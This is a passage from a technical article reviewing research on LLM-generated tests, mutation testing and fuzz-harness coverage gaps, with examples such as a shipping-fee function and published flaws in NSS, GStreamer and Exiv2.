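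The study has other limits. Many of the fault-revealing tests that the researchers inspected by hand caught obvious changes that a programmer would be unlikely to make, so real faults may be harder to reveal. The researchers also selected pull requests with incomplete coverage and faults that the existing suites had missed, which focused the study on the places where testing was weakest. Nobody reviewed the generated tests before they joined the suite, whereas Meta's engineers rejected some of TestGen-LLM's. The results come from one small model. The researchers suggest that a stronger model might produce even more fault-enforcing tests, because it would better follow the instruction to make the test pass, but they didn't try one.

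The experiment also does not show how many fault-enforcing tests had the wrong expected result from the start and how many got it during revision, because it had no comparison group without revisions.

### When the model expects something other than the code

Models don't always base their tests on the code they are given. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 22,374 variants of short Java and Python programs from the public Project CodeNet collection. They kept only programs for which the model had first written a suite that passed completely on the original. They then changed each program and, in a fresh session, asked the model for a new high-coverage suite that would pass on the changed code. The model had one chance to fix compilation errors but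 could not correct wrong assertions.

Some of the changes, usually to a single line, altered what the program did. In one case, the original program read *n* strings and counted the distinct ones, but the altered version read only *n* − 1. GPT-5.2 was given only the altered version, yet it wrote a test that supplied ten distinct strings and expected the answer 10. The altered program printed 9, so the test failed.

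The models wrote 119,163 tests across all the programs with altered behaviour, and 23,977 of them failed. Haroon and colleagues ran the failing tests on the original programs, where 23,737 (99%) passed while executing the part that had changed. They regard this as a weakness because they treat each change as a new requirement that the tests should reflect. They conclude that the models were repeating patterns from their training data instead of reading the code.

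But a programmer might well write `range(n - 1)` by mistake, in which case 10 is the right answer and the test reveals the fault. The other changes in the study, such as swapping "and" for "or" or plus for minus, also resemble ordinary programming errors. Nothing in the code shows whether a change was intended, yet the usual loop would discard all 23,737 tests or have a model "repair" them until they agreed with the new code.

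About 20% of the tests in this study failed on the altered program and passed on the original, against 2.4% to 4.8% in the study by Charoosaei and colleagues. Much of the gap is probably due to the programs tested. A model can easily guess or remember the purpose of a short program that counts different strings, but the purpose of a function deep inside SciPy is harder to recognise. Haroon and colleagues also didn't press the models to revise wrong assertions or try to exclude changes that existing tests would catch. The 20% is therefore a poor guide to what a tester would find in a large project, but it shows that models can produce many tests that contradict the code.

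Not all failing tests are this useful. The researchers also made changes that did not affect the program's behaviour, such as renaming variables, adding misleading comments or inserting an empty `else` block. The average pass rate still fell from 100% to 79%. Since the behaviour had not changed, these failures were errors in the tests.

This is difficult to reconcile with the 99%. If harmless edits led the models to write so many invalid tests, edits that altered behaviour should have done so too, and those tests would have failed on the original programs. Different ways of counting may explain part of the discrepancy. The average pass rate on the programs with altered behaviour was 66.5%, although the 23,977 failures make up only a fifth of the tests. Until someone explains the difference, the 99% is a doubtful guide to how often a failing test is worth reading.

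### Tests designed to fail

Meta has tried the opposite rule. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes "catching" tests, which pass on the code before a proposed change and fail on the code after it. Such a test shows that the change has altered some behaviour. If the programmer didn't intend this, the test has caught a bug before it entered the main codebase. These tests do not stay in the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them, according to a Meta engineering blog post from February 2026.

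The company runs the system overnight on changes that another program has flagged as risky. One version treats the proposed change as if it were a bug and asks a model for tests that give different results on the old and new code. A more elaborate version has a model infer the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary, and list what could go wrong. The model then creates copies of the old code that contain these mistakes, and writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the copies. The system runs those tests on the proposed change, and any that fail become candidates for investigation.

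The researchers compared the two versions with Meta's existing generators, which were built to produce passing tests. These include TestGen-LLM and ACH, which writes tests to detect planted faults. The table counts how many of the 22,126 tests passed on the old code and failed on the new.

| How the tests arose | Tests | Candidates | Per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance, during normal use of ACH | 13,001 | 29 | 2 |
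| TestGen-LLM on the old code, coverage filter on | 1,440 | 14 | 10 |
| TestGen-LLM on the old code, coverage filter off | 4,499 | 89 | 20 |
| ACH on the old code | 754 | 6 | 8 |
| Treating the change as a bug | 1,621 | 41 | 25 |
| Inferring the intention and its risks | 811 | 52 | 64 |

Only 2,432 of the tests came from the two versions that take the change into account. Becker and colleagues say that these versions produced about four times as many candidates per test as the generators designed for passing tests. That ratio holds for ACH and for TestGen-LLM with its usual coverage filter. With the filter off, TestGen-LLM did better, and the advantage shrinks to about double. The filter seems to have removed tests that would have detected a change in behaviour, which is another reason not to discard a test merely because it adds no line coverage.

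### Sorting real bugs from bad tests

A candidate shows only that behaviour changed, and most changes to a program are meant to change its behaviour. Becker and colleagues therefore sort the candidates before involving the programmer.

Some of the sorting follows fixed rules. A failure is probably a false alarm if the test runner broke, a web server was down, or the test depends on internal details, such as how many times one function calls another. Faulty mocks (stand-ins for other parts of the system) also commonly cause false alarms. A failure suggests a real bug if a value changes from true to false although nobody edited the expression that defines it, or if any behaviour changes when the programmer meant only to tidy the code.

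Each of three language models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) also estimates how likely a failure is to be an unexpected bug, based on the test, the error, the code change and the change's inferred purpose. People then examine the failures that seem more likely to be bugs and decide whether to contact the programmer.

Meta cut human review by about 70% by discarding the candidates with the lowest model scores. The paper also reports over 98% precision in recognising false alarms among 600 candidates, but a footnote warns against relying on that number. Nearly all the candidates were false alarms, so a program that labelled every candidate a false alarm would also have scored well. The researchers believe, from experience rather than measurement, that they lost no real bugs by discarding the low scorers.

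The rules and the models agreed with each other no more often than expected by chance. Becker and colleagues take this to mean that the two detect different things. In support, they compare changes that reviewers accepted with changes that reviewers rejected or programmers abandoned. For tests from the simpler version, the scores differed between the two groups in the expected direction. For tests based on the inferred intention, only one of six such comparisons was statistically significant. The rules and models may well complement each other, but the evidence is thin.

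Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team took 41 candidates to programmers, and 8 were real bugs. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 candidates, about 80%, were false alarms, even after all the sorting. Programmers said that dismissing one took only a few minutes, because the team described the change in behaviour and asked whether they had expected it, instead of sending them a test to debug. This estimate leaves out the time of the engineers, four by the end, who sorted the candidates by hand. The study also can't show how many bugs the tests missed.

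In the shipping fee example, the method would work well if the code had once been correct. Suppose the old version had `>=` and a programmer changed it to `>` while tidying up. The test `fee(100) == 0` would pass on the old version and fail on the new one, and the programmer would get a question such as "An order of exactly 100 euros used to ship free and now has a 5 euro shipping fee. Is that intended?" Anyone who knows the shop's rule can answer without reading a test.

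If the function had used `>` from the beginning, the method would find nothing, because it uses the old code as the oracle and the old code is wrong. It would raise its first alarm when somebody corrected the comparison, because an order of 100 euros would then ship free. That alarm does no harm, since it comes as a question and the programmer can confirm the change. A fault-enforcing test in the permanent suite would fail after the same repair, without giving the programmer that question.

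### A procedure for a failing test

The steps below combine practices from these studies, but no study has tested them together. If there are too many failures to examine them all, it makes sense to start, as Meta does, with those that raise a question someone can answer quickly.

1. Save the test and its error message before anyone edits them. The model may repair imports, setup code and compilation errors, but it shouldn't change the expected result.

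2. Run the test several more times and look for causes outside the program, such as a missing module, a faulty mock or a server that is down. This will explain only some of the failures. Of the 4,763 invalid tests in the study by Charoosaei and colleagues, only 5% failed because they could not load.

3. If an earlier version of the program exists, run the test on that too. If it passes there, ask the person who made the change whether they meant to alter the behaviour. If it fails on both versions, the code may still be wrong, because the fault may be older than the change.

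4. Look for a statement in the specification that settles the expected result, and don't use the program's output to decide. The shop's rule supports `fee(100) == 0`, so there the code is wrong. It contradicts `fee(50) == 0`, so the tester can correct that test, noting the sentence that justifies the new value. If the specification doesn't settle the matter, as with refunds, the test should stay out of the suite until someone has decided.

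5. If the code is wrong, repair it and run the test again to confirm that it now passes. Then run the rest of the suite. If `fee(100) == 5` is in there, it will now fail, and the tester should check it against the shop's rule in the same way before undoing the repair. The rule contradicts it, so the tester should delete it.

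## Measuring how much the assertions check

A passing test may check almost nothing, and coverage doesn't show this. To find out how much a suite checks, a tester can read its assertions or use mutation testing.

### Tests that hardly check anything

The five tests below are meant to check the fee for an order of exactly 100 euros. `Mock` creates a stand-in that returns whatever value the test gives it.

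```
def test_runs():
    fee(100)

def test_returns_something():
    assert fee(100) is not None

def test_prints():
    print(fee(100))

def test_with_mock():
    fee = Mock(return_value=0)
    assert fee(100) == 0

def test_swallows_failure():
    try:
        assert fee(100) == 0
    except AssertionError:
        pass
```

All five tests pass on both the faulty function and the correct one. `test_runs` fails only if the function crashes, and `test_returns_something` accepts any number. `test_prints` leaves the checking to whoever reads the output.

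`test_with_mock` and `test_swallows_failure` even contain the right expected result. But `test_with_mock` never calls the real function, so it compares the expected 0 with a 0 that the test supplied. `test_swallows_failure` makes the right comparison and then discards the failure. An `if` statement can also let a wrong result pass, for example when a test runs its assertion only if the fee is 0.

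Testers have good reasons to use mocks, such as to avoid charging a real credit card, but a misleading mock is harder to spot in a longer test. A checkout test might replace `fee` with a mock that returns 0 and then require a total of 100 euros. The test checks the addition, but a reader could easily think it checks the shipping rule.

### How often coding agents write such tests

*An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of coding agents' pull requests that touched a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. The study did not assess whether the tests were any good.

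Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined the assertions in the same 33,596 pull requests, which five agents had submitted to 2,807 popular GitHub projects. They searched the lines added to each of 86,156 test files. They counted a file's additions as weak if they contained no assertions, or only checks that something exists, true-or-false checks that compare no value, checks that the program called a mock, or comparisons with a stored snapshot of earlier output. They counted additions as strong if they compared values or checked for an error, a type or the presence of an item. By this measure, 80.2% of the files had weak additions.

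That figure probably overstates the problem. If an agent renames a variable in a file full of good assertions, the added lines may contain no assertion, and the change then counts as weak. Newly created files are a fairer measure, and the share of them with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also submitted 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects one agent as it was in 2025. However, "strong" refers only to an assertion's form, so `fee(100) == 5` would count as strong because it compares values, whether or not 5 is the correct fee.

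Maintainers merged 72.6% of the pull requests that had only weak assertions and 59.7% of those that combined several strong kinds. The pull requests with strong assertions were much larger, and once Banik and colleagues adjusted for size, agent, project popularity, task type and programming language, strong assertions were associated with somewhat higher odds of a merge.

Banik and colleagues' study has no human comparison group. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared Python test files written by agents and by people and found little difference, with 85.4% of the agents' assertions classed as strong, against 88.1% of the people's. These figures are not directly comparable with Banik and colleagues' 80.2% because the two studies count different things. Jhanglani and colleagues counted assertions, so a test without any does not lower their percentage. They also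 classed `assertTrue(is_valid(x))` as strong because it calls a function that may do real checking.

Comparisons of this kind can also mislead because agents and people often work on different projects. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Testing with Coding Agents* by comparing pull requests within the same project. They analysed 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, and 18,375 of these pull requests showed traces of a coding agent. Within a project, the odds that an added test had an oracle were 1.71 times as high when an agent had taken part. Developers had often worked on these merged contributions too, so the result is weak evidence of what agents write unaided, and a test that has an oracle may still have a poor one.

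Other comparisons are similarly mixed. In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found a median of two assertions in agents' tests and one in people's across nine TypeScript projects. They left open whether the extra assertions catch more faults. An earlier study by Milanese's group, *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026), found that badly structured tests, including empty ones and ones that check only under some condition, were about equally common with and without agents.

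Mocks are an exception. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 and found that agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. It didn't establish how many mocks were unnecessary.

Printed values appear mainly in the tests that agents write for themselves while fixing a bug. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) analysed six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and found that their tests printed values much more often than they asserted anything. When the researchers changed the prompts of four agents to get more or fewer tests, the number of solved issues did not change significantly. The agents were using these tests to observe the program's behaviour, which is a sensible way to debug. But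 if a test that only prints values ends up in a project's test suite, it adds coverage without checking the results.

Together, these studies give little reason to think that agents generally write weaker assertions than people on the same project. They also give good reason not to treat the presence of test files as evidence of checking, whether agents or people wrote them.

### Mutation testing step by step

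Reading assertions is slow, and an assertion that looks strict may still miss a change that matters. Mutation testing measures their effect directly.

A mutation tool starts with a program and a test suite that passes on it. The tool applies operators, which are rules for making small changes, such as swapping `>` for `>=`, replacing a number or inverting a condition. Each change produces a separate copy of the program, called a mutant, and the tool runs the suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails. Otherwise the mutant survives, which means the suite didn't detect the change.

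Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If the shop dealt only in whole euros, changing the 100 in `total > 100` to 100.5 would make no difference to any order, so no correct test could kill the resulting mutant. Testers call such mutants equivalent and leave them out of the mutation score:

mutation score = killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants that are not equivalent)

The table shows five mutations of the faulty shipping function, `return 0 if total > 100 else 5`. One test suite only calls the function with totals of 150 and 50 euros, while the other also asserts the right fees.

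| Change | `fee(150)` and `fee(50)`, no assertions | `fee(150) == 0` and `fee(50) == 5` |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | survives | survives |
| `>` becomes `<` | survives | killed |
| `100` becomes `101` | survives | survives |
| `0` becomes `1` | survives | killed |
| `5` becomes `6` | survives | killed |
| Mutation score | 0% | 60% |

Both suites have 100% coverage. Adding `is not None` checks to the suite without assertions would leave its mutation score at 0%, because every mutant returns a number. The two mutants that survive the suite with assertions show which inputs it lacks. Only an order of exactly 100 euros can kill the `>=` mutant, and only an order above 100 and up to 101 can kill the mutant with 101.

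No procedure can identify all equivalent mutants automatically, so someone has to examine the surviving mutants to find out which ones matter. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of all mutants are equivalent. Running a large suite on thousands of mutants also takes a lot of computing time.

A suite can also kill a mutant by accident. Suppose a mutant makes `fee` return nothing, and a test adds the fee to the price of the order. The addition crashes and the test fails, although no assertion checks the fee. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* proposes a narrower measure, oracle strength. This measure changes only the value that an assertion ought to check, and gives credit only if an assertion then fails. A check gets no credit if the test suppresses its failure, as `test_swallows_failure` does.

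Coverage and mutation score can differ widely on real generated tests. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports one set of generated tests for a short Java program that had 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%. The paper attributes such results to missing corner cases. For a function that checks dates, the model would test the 0th of April and dates well inside the month, but often not the 1st, so a mutant that rejected the 1st survived. Missing corner cases probably can't explain a score as low as 4%, though, because many mutants invert a condition or always return the same answer, and almost any assertion about a result kills some of those.

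### Giving the surviving mutants back to the model

A surviving mutant identifies a specific change to the code that the tests don't detect, and several tools give such mutants to a language model so that it can write the missing tests. One of these tools, MutGen, built by Wang and colleagues, removes the comments from the code, has a model summarise what the code does in up to three sentences, and runs an ordinary mutation tool. The model then receives the summary, the code and a list of the mutants, which gives each one's line, the change made and whether the existing tests killed it. The model writes new tests and can try to repair those that fail, and MutGen keeps the ones that pass. The cycle repeats until the mutation score stops rising.

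For the date function, the initial mutation report showed that the tests had killed four of 30 mutants. After one round of this feedback, the model had written 13 tests that killed 70%. Over 204 short Java programs, MutGen reached mutation scores of 89.5% on one benchmark and 89.1% on another, and did better than EvoSuite and a plain prompt. The researchers assume that tests with higher mutation scores find more real faults, but they didn't measure that.

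*Test vs Mutant*, by Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), measured how much the assertions check. Their tool, AdverTest, uses two model-driven agents, one to write tests and one to write mutants. The agents take turns, and the test writer always goes last. For each surviving mutant, the test writer receives the line of code before and after the change and tries to kill the mutant. The mutant writer then adds mutants on lines that the tests don't reach, and new variations on lines where earlier mutants survived.

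On 200 real bugs from Defects4J, AdverTest's suites detected 66.6%, compared with 61.4% for HITS, the best of the other LLM tools in the study, and 44.4% for EvoSuite, which had the highest coverage of all. One bug that only AdverTest caught was in a charting library, where a block wider than its container led to a negative width and a crash. Ordinary layouts ran the faulty line without failing. A mutant that swapped `Math.max` for `Math.min` on that line survived the initial tests, and the model then wrote a test in which the block was too wide.

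The researchers also removed parts of the tool to see what each contributed, using a weaker model and 50 of the bugs.

| Version of AdverTest | Bugs detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 54% | 88% |
| Mutants from a rule-based tool | 46% | 86% |
| Model knows that mutants survived, but not which | 40% | 78% |
| Feedback on coverage only | 34% | 80% |
| No feedback rounds | 26% | 69% |

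Coverage feedback led to slightly more coverage than the vague hint about surviving mutants, but fewer detected bugs. With only 50 bugs, differences of a few percentage points mean little, and the complete tool and the version with rule-based mutants differ by only four bugs. The ten-bug gap between full mutant feedback and coverage feedback is better evidence that the details of the mutants help.

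AdverTest and all the tools it was compared with generated their tests from the repaired version of each program, and the researchers then ran those tests on the buggy version. They explain that a tool given the buggy version "would simply encode the buggy behavior as expected". These detection rates therefore measure how well such tests would catch a bug introduced later, not one already in the code.

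Meta states the same aim for ACH (Automated Compliance Hardening), one of its existing generators mentioned in the previous section. An engineer describes a worrying kind of bug in ordinary language, such as a leak of private data. A model writes mutants containing bugs of that kind, the system checks for equivalent ones, and a model writes tests that kill the rest. Meta has used ACH on Facebook Feed, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp to guard against regressions. It says the tests are guaranteed to catch the fault. That guarantee covers the mutants the tests were run against, and how well the tests catch real bugs depends on how closely the mutants resemble them. Meta's description doesn't include the number of real bugs ACH has caught.

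### Who writes the mutants

A rule-based tool applies its operators wherever they fit, regardless of the program's purpose, so it produces many useless mutants. A model can choose more useful ones, especially if it is given the tests.

Kiele and colleagues measured how much this helps. They gave a model a task description, a correct solution and a few basic tests, and asked it to write a mutant, a copy of the solution with one subtle bug that the tests would miss. They then ran a much larger set of tests, hidden from the model, to check whether the mutant was faulty. Of the 164 mutants that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for HumanEval, 144 (88%) passed the basic tests and failed the larger set. Without seeing the tests, the same model produced only 20 such mutants (12%). Of the 2,841 mutants generated by the rule-based tool mutmut, 126 (4.4%) met the same criteria. On MBPP, the corresponding rates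 were 79%, 23% and 5.7%.

Smaller models were less reliable. GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded on 32% of the HumanEval tasks when it could see the tests. Feedback could replace much of the benefit of seeing the tests. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had up to three attempts and was told how each one had failed, its success rate without the tests rose from 12% to 83.5%.

The researchers also examined 65 of Gemini's mutants that passed even the larger set. They judged that nine were equivalent to the original and 49 contained real faults. The other seven differed from the original only where the task description left the behaviour open. One task, for instance, was to merge three dictionaries, but its description didn't specify which value to keep if two of them contained the same key. Like the refund in the shipping example, such a mutant reveals a decision that nobody has made. One researcher did all the judging,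 so the exact numbers are uncertain.

These mutants are useful for listing gaps in a test suite but not for scoring it. The model designed them to survive, so a low kill rate is expected from any suite. Real projects also have no larger hidden set of tests. Kiele and colleagues recommend treating each surviving mutant as a suggestion for a developer to review.

A model that chooses the mutants may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the tests. In AdverTest, the same model writes both. If it overlooks refunds, it will write no test with a negative total and no mutant that treats negative totals differently, and the omission will not lower the score. Chang and colleagues found a related problem when they adapted AdverTest to Python and tried it on 12 recent bugs. The model writing the mutants had concentrated on some lines and left others with none, including many that mattered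 for the bugs. AdverTest detected seven of the bugs. After the researchers instructed it to put mutants on every neglected line that the tests ran, it detected 11.

Twelve bugs is a small sample, but the remedy takes little work, and a rule-based tool does the same thing automatically. Rule-based operators don't depend on anyone's understanding of the program, but they can only change existing code, and the shipping function has no line about refunds. With a tool like ACH, someone at the shop could supply the idea that both kinds of mutant generator lack by writing "refunds that get charged for shipping". That description could lead the model to produce a mutant that no rule-based operator would.

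### When the mutant is the correct program

All of these methods treat the current program as correct. In the faulty shipping function, changing `>` to `>=` is an ordinary mutation, and the resulting mutant is the program the shop wanted.

The suite with `fee(150) == 0` and `fee(50) == 5` kills three of the five mutants in the table above. Suppose a model adds the fault-enforcing test `fee(100) == 5`. This test passes on the faulty program and fails on the `>=` mutant, which correctly charges nothing. The suite now kills four of the five mutants, so its score rises from 60% to 80%.

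Now suppose the model instead adds `fee(100) == 0`, which fails on the unchanged program. MutGen would have the model repair the test or drop it, and AdverTest's scoring ignores any failure that also occurs on the unchanged program. The score stays at 60%, although this is the only one of these tests that reveals the fault.

Feeding surviving mutants back to a model makes the problem worse in this case. The tool would report that the `>=` mutant survives and request a test that passes on the current code and fails on the mutant. Because the mutant is the correct program, any test that meets this request is fault-enforcing by definition, and a more capable model would produce such a test more reliably.

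A high mutation score thus shows that the assertions are sensitive to changes in the program, but not that their expected results are right. This exact problem can arise only when the fault is a single small change away from the correct program. Many mistakes in comparison signs and constants are that small, as were all the faults planted in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. When a fault is larger, no single mutant is the correct program, but a suite can still score highly by recording wrong answers precisely.

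A tester can avoid the trap by deciding which version is right before anyone writes the test. For the `>=` mutant, the question is whether shipping an order of exactly 100 euros should cost 5 euros or nothing. The shop's rule answers this, so the surviving mutant leads the tester to the fault. The decision requires a person, or a model that is given the rule but not told which version is current. Nobody appears to have tested how well this works.

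### Mutation scores on faults made by models

Hamidi and colleagues in effect ran a large version of the shipping example. Models wrote 233,300 programs, some from ordinary task descriptions and some from deliberately defective ones. Of these, 73,785 behaved differently from the reference implementation. The researchers dropped 43,272 because at least a quarter of the available tests triggered their faults, then kept the hardest of the rest for each model and task, which left the 6,066 hard faults.

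A model then wrote a pool of tests for the programs. The researchers drew tests from the pool at random and kept a test only if it raised the score on the criterion under study, which was statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. They stopped when the kept tests scored as high as the whole pool, and repeated the procedure 100 times for each fault and criterion.

The paper's abstract reports that mutation testing marginally outperformed coverage in both triggering and detecting faults, but its detailed results don't support this. They consist of 20 rates for each criterion, one for every combination of five models and four benchmarks. The table gives the plain average of the 20 rates, then the average weighted by the number of faults in each combination.

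| Suites chosen by | Triggered, plain average | Detected, plain average | Triggered, weighted | Detected, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% | 37.3% | 1.0% |
| Branch coverage | 39.0% | 2.0% | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Mutation score | 32.3% | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.6% |

Branch coverage triggered the most faults on either calculation. Mutation testing detected the most only in the weighted average, because it did best on BigCodeBench, which supplied nearly two-thirds of the faults. The differences in detection are tiny on both calculations. The paper's discussion of its results concludes that no criterion was consistently better, which fits the numbers more closely than the abstract does. Suites built using any of the three criteria were little better than the same number of tests chosen at random, so the heavy computation that mutation testing requires is hard to justify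 for this purpose.

The shipping example makes the low detection rates less surprising. The tests and the mutants both started from faulty programs, so a test could help raise the score by requiring the wrong answer. Choosing tests from a pool also cannot produce a correct assertion that the pool doesn't contain.

The paper's definition of a killed mutant may also have contributed to the result. It requires only that the mutant's output differ from the original's, not that a test fail. The wording leaves unclear whether the researchers applied this literally. If they did, they selected tests for their inputs and gave no credit for assertions, so the experiment would be weak evidence about mutation testing as people normally practise it.

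Having a model rewrite the assertions from the task description made more difference than the selection criterion did. The rewritten assertions improved only the suites chosen by mutation, raising their average detection from 1.8% to about 8.5%, although detection fell from 2.7% to zero in one combination.

These results contrast with a long line of research on faults that people made. Hamidi and colleagues cite evidence that artificial faults are often "coupled" with human ones, meaning that tests that catch the artificial faults tend to catch the human ones too. They also cite a 2017 study in which suites with high mutation scores found more real faults than suites chosen by coverage. AdverTest's results on the programmers' bugs in Defects4J agree with these findings.

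Hamidi and colleagues infer that models make different kinds of mistakes from people, so mutants designed to imitate human mistakes don't represent those made by models. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish this because it includes no human-made faults for comparison. It also differs from the AdverTest experiment in a way that could matter just as much, since AdverTest's model wrote tests for correct code and theirs wrote tests for faulty code. Separating the two explanations would require running the same procedure on human-made and model-made faults, with the tests written once from the correct version and once from the faulty one.

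## Finding the inputs a fuzz harness leaves out

Every fuzzing input passes through a harness that somebody wrote, so fuzzing can still depend on the tester's assumptions, though it seems to depend on them less than written tests do. People wrote most of the harnesses discussed in this section, so the omissions in those harnesses are not evidence about language models. However, a model writing a harness has to make the same choices.

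### What the harness decides

This is a small harness for a C version of `fee`. libFuzzer calls it repeatedly, each time with a new string of bytes and its length.

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 1) return 0;
    int total = data[0] % 201;
    fee(total);
    return 0;
}
```

The third line divides the first byte by 201 and keeps the remainder, which gives a total between 0 and 200. The fuzzer will soon try all 201 totals and cover all of `fee`. It will never try the refund of −120 or an order of 10,001 euros, because no byte produces a total below 0 or above 200.

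The harness also ignores the fee that the function returns, so the fuzzer would report nothing about refunds even if the tester widened the range to include them. To catch the wrong fee at 100 euros, the harness would need an assertion based on the shop's rule, such as one that stops the program if the fee is not 0 for a total of 100 or more.

Harnesses for larger programs involve more choices of this kind. They call only some functions, usually in a fixed order and with one configuration. They may also reject inputs that are too short, too long or malformed. The way the tester builds the program matters too, because a coverage-guided fuzzer relies on instrumentation, extra instructions that the compiler adds to record which code has run. If the tester compiles a library without instrumentation, the fuzzer can't detect when an input reaches new code there.

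Fuzzers impose their own limits on input size and running time. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, by a researcher at the company's Security Lab, mentions a default cap of 1 MB in the fuzzer AFL and typical time limits of 1 to 10 milliseconds per input. These limits keep fuzzing fast, but they exclude some real flaws. One in the library libxml2 needs an input of more than 2 GB. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, requires a counter to pass 2³², which took 12 hours in a demonstration. GitHub recommends other methods for such cases, including reading the code.

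### The oversized signature in NSS

Ormandy (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, described a serious flaw in Mozilla's cryptography library NSS and tried to explain why years of fuzzing had missed it. When NSS verified certain digital signatures, it first copied each one into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking that it would fit. A longer signature overwrote the memory after the buffer, including pointers to functions NSS was about to call.

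Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw critical. It did not affect Firefox, but Mozilla warned that it could affect other programs that use NSS to verify signatures, such as Thunderbird and LibreOffice.

The faulty code dated from 2003 and had been exploitable since 2012. NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and Mozilla also ran its own fuzzers. Mozilla made nightly builds of NSS with AddressSanitizer, which would easily have caught the overflow if any input had triggered it.

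Ormandy found that the harnesses tested the parts of NSS separately. One decoded data in the format that certificates use and then discarded the result. It might well have produced an oversized key, but it never used a key to verify a signature. Harnesses for encrypted connections did run the verification code, but always with the same certificates their writers had built in. The OSS-Fuzz report combined coverage from all the NSS fuzzers, so the verification code looked well tested even though none of the fuzzers that reached it could supply an oversized signature.

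Ormandy also criticised the fuzzers' 10,000-byte cap on inputs, since NSS itself had no such limit. The cap probably mattered less for this flaw. The certificate in Ormandy's demonstration contains a key and a signature of 2,076 bytes each, so it would have fitted within the cap. Even without the cap, a harness that discards its keys or never changes its certificates would have missed the flaw.

An experimental fuzzer finally exposed the flaw. It recorded the chain of function calls that led to each piece of code, and it cut certificates into their component records and recombined them. Ormandy doubted that either technique was necessary and saw no reason why much simpler fuzzing couldn't have found the flaw earlier. He therefore recommended simple changes: making the decoding harness use the objects it creates, raising the cap to 16,777,215 bytes (the largest certificate a server can present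 when it opens an encrypted connection), and reporting coverage for each fuzzer separately.

### GStreamer, DjVuLibre and Exiv2

GStreamer, which Ubuntu uses to play media files and make thumbnails of them, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in 2024. The fuzzing had missed them largely because GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code. The cryptography library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers. GitHub suggests that developers often assume a project is safe once they have enrolled it, and stop checking what the fuzzers reach.

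The way fuzzers alter files was another obstacle. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* explains that an MP4 file consists of nested boxes, each beginning with its own size. An ordinary fuzzer inserts or deletes bytes without correcting the size of the box or of the boxes around it, so it rarely produces a consistent file with a new structure.

The researcher wrote a generator that builds a random tree of boxes, gives each one a type, adds some filler, and calculates the sizes from the innermost boxes outwards. Starting from about 4 million of these small files, the fuzzer found flaws in the MP4 and MKV parsers that it had missed before. Some of the 29 vulnerabilities were in other formats, and GitHub doesn't separate the generator's contribution from the effect of fuzzing neglected code. Many flaws remained, and by July 2026 the numbering of that year's advisories in GStreamer's *Security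 Center* had reached 55.

Evince, a common document viewer on Linux, uses Poppler to display PDF files. Poppler had 16 fuzzers in OSS-Fuzz and about 60% coverage. GitHub infers from low coverage figures that the external libraries Poppler relies on weren't instrumented. Evince also opens DjVu files, an older format for scanned documents, with DjVuLibre, which OSS-Fuzz didn't test at all.

Kevin Backhouse, another GitHub researcher, points out that Evince recognises a DjVu document even if its name ends in ".pdf" and passes it to DjVuLibre, so people may open DjVu files without realising it. Backhouse built such a file, which ran a command of the attacker's choice when a user opened it. A colleague had found the underlying memory error by fuzzing while studying Evince. Someone who began with Poppler would have had no reason to look at DjVuLibre, however good the Poppler harnesses were.

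Exiv2 reads and changes the metadata in image files, such as the date of a photograph. Backhouse (2021) enrolled it in OSS-Fuzz, which led to "quite a few more bugs" being found. In 2025, outside researchers reported two further flaws that appear only when Exiv2 writes metadata. The command-line option `fixiso` can trigger one of them (NIST, *CVE-2025-26623 Detail*), and `delete` can trigger the other (FreeBSD's security list). GitHub's explanation is that researchers concentrate on code that reads files, because attackers can reach it most easily, and neglect code that writes them.

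This is probably only part of the answer. A Guix build log for an older version of Exiv2 lists a harness called `fuzz-read-print-write.cpp`, so the writing code had presumably received some fuzzing. A harness that writes metadata back unchanged could still miss a fault that appears only after a particular change, such as a deletion. The `fixiso` flaw also affects only versions 0.28.0 to 0.28.4, so fuzzing may not have missed it for as many years as the enrolment date suggests.

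Another gap came to light in March 2026. Backhouse wrote in the announcement of Exiv2 0.28.8 that an outside report of a minor flaw had "uncovered a gap in our fuzzing coverage". The maintainers wrote a new harness to cover the gap, and it found another vulnerability. One of the flaws fixed in this release was in the code for preview images, which runs only with an extra option such as `-pp`, according to the NixOS security tracker. In August, *Exiv2 0.28.9 released* (Backhouse, 2026) announced fixes for seven more vulnerabilities.

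### Harnesses that fall behind the code

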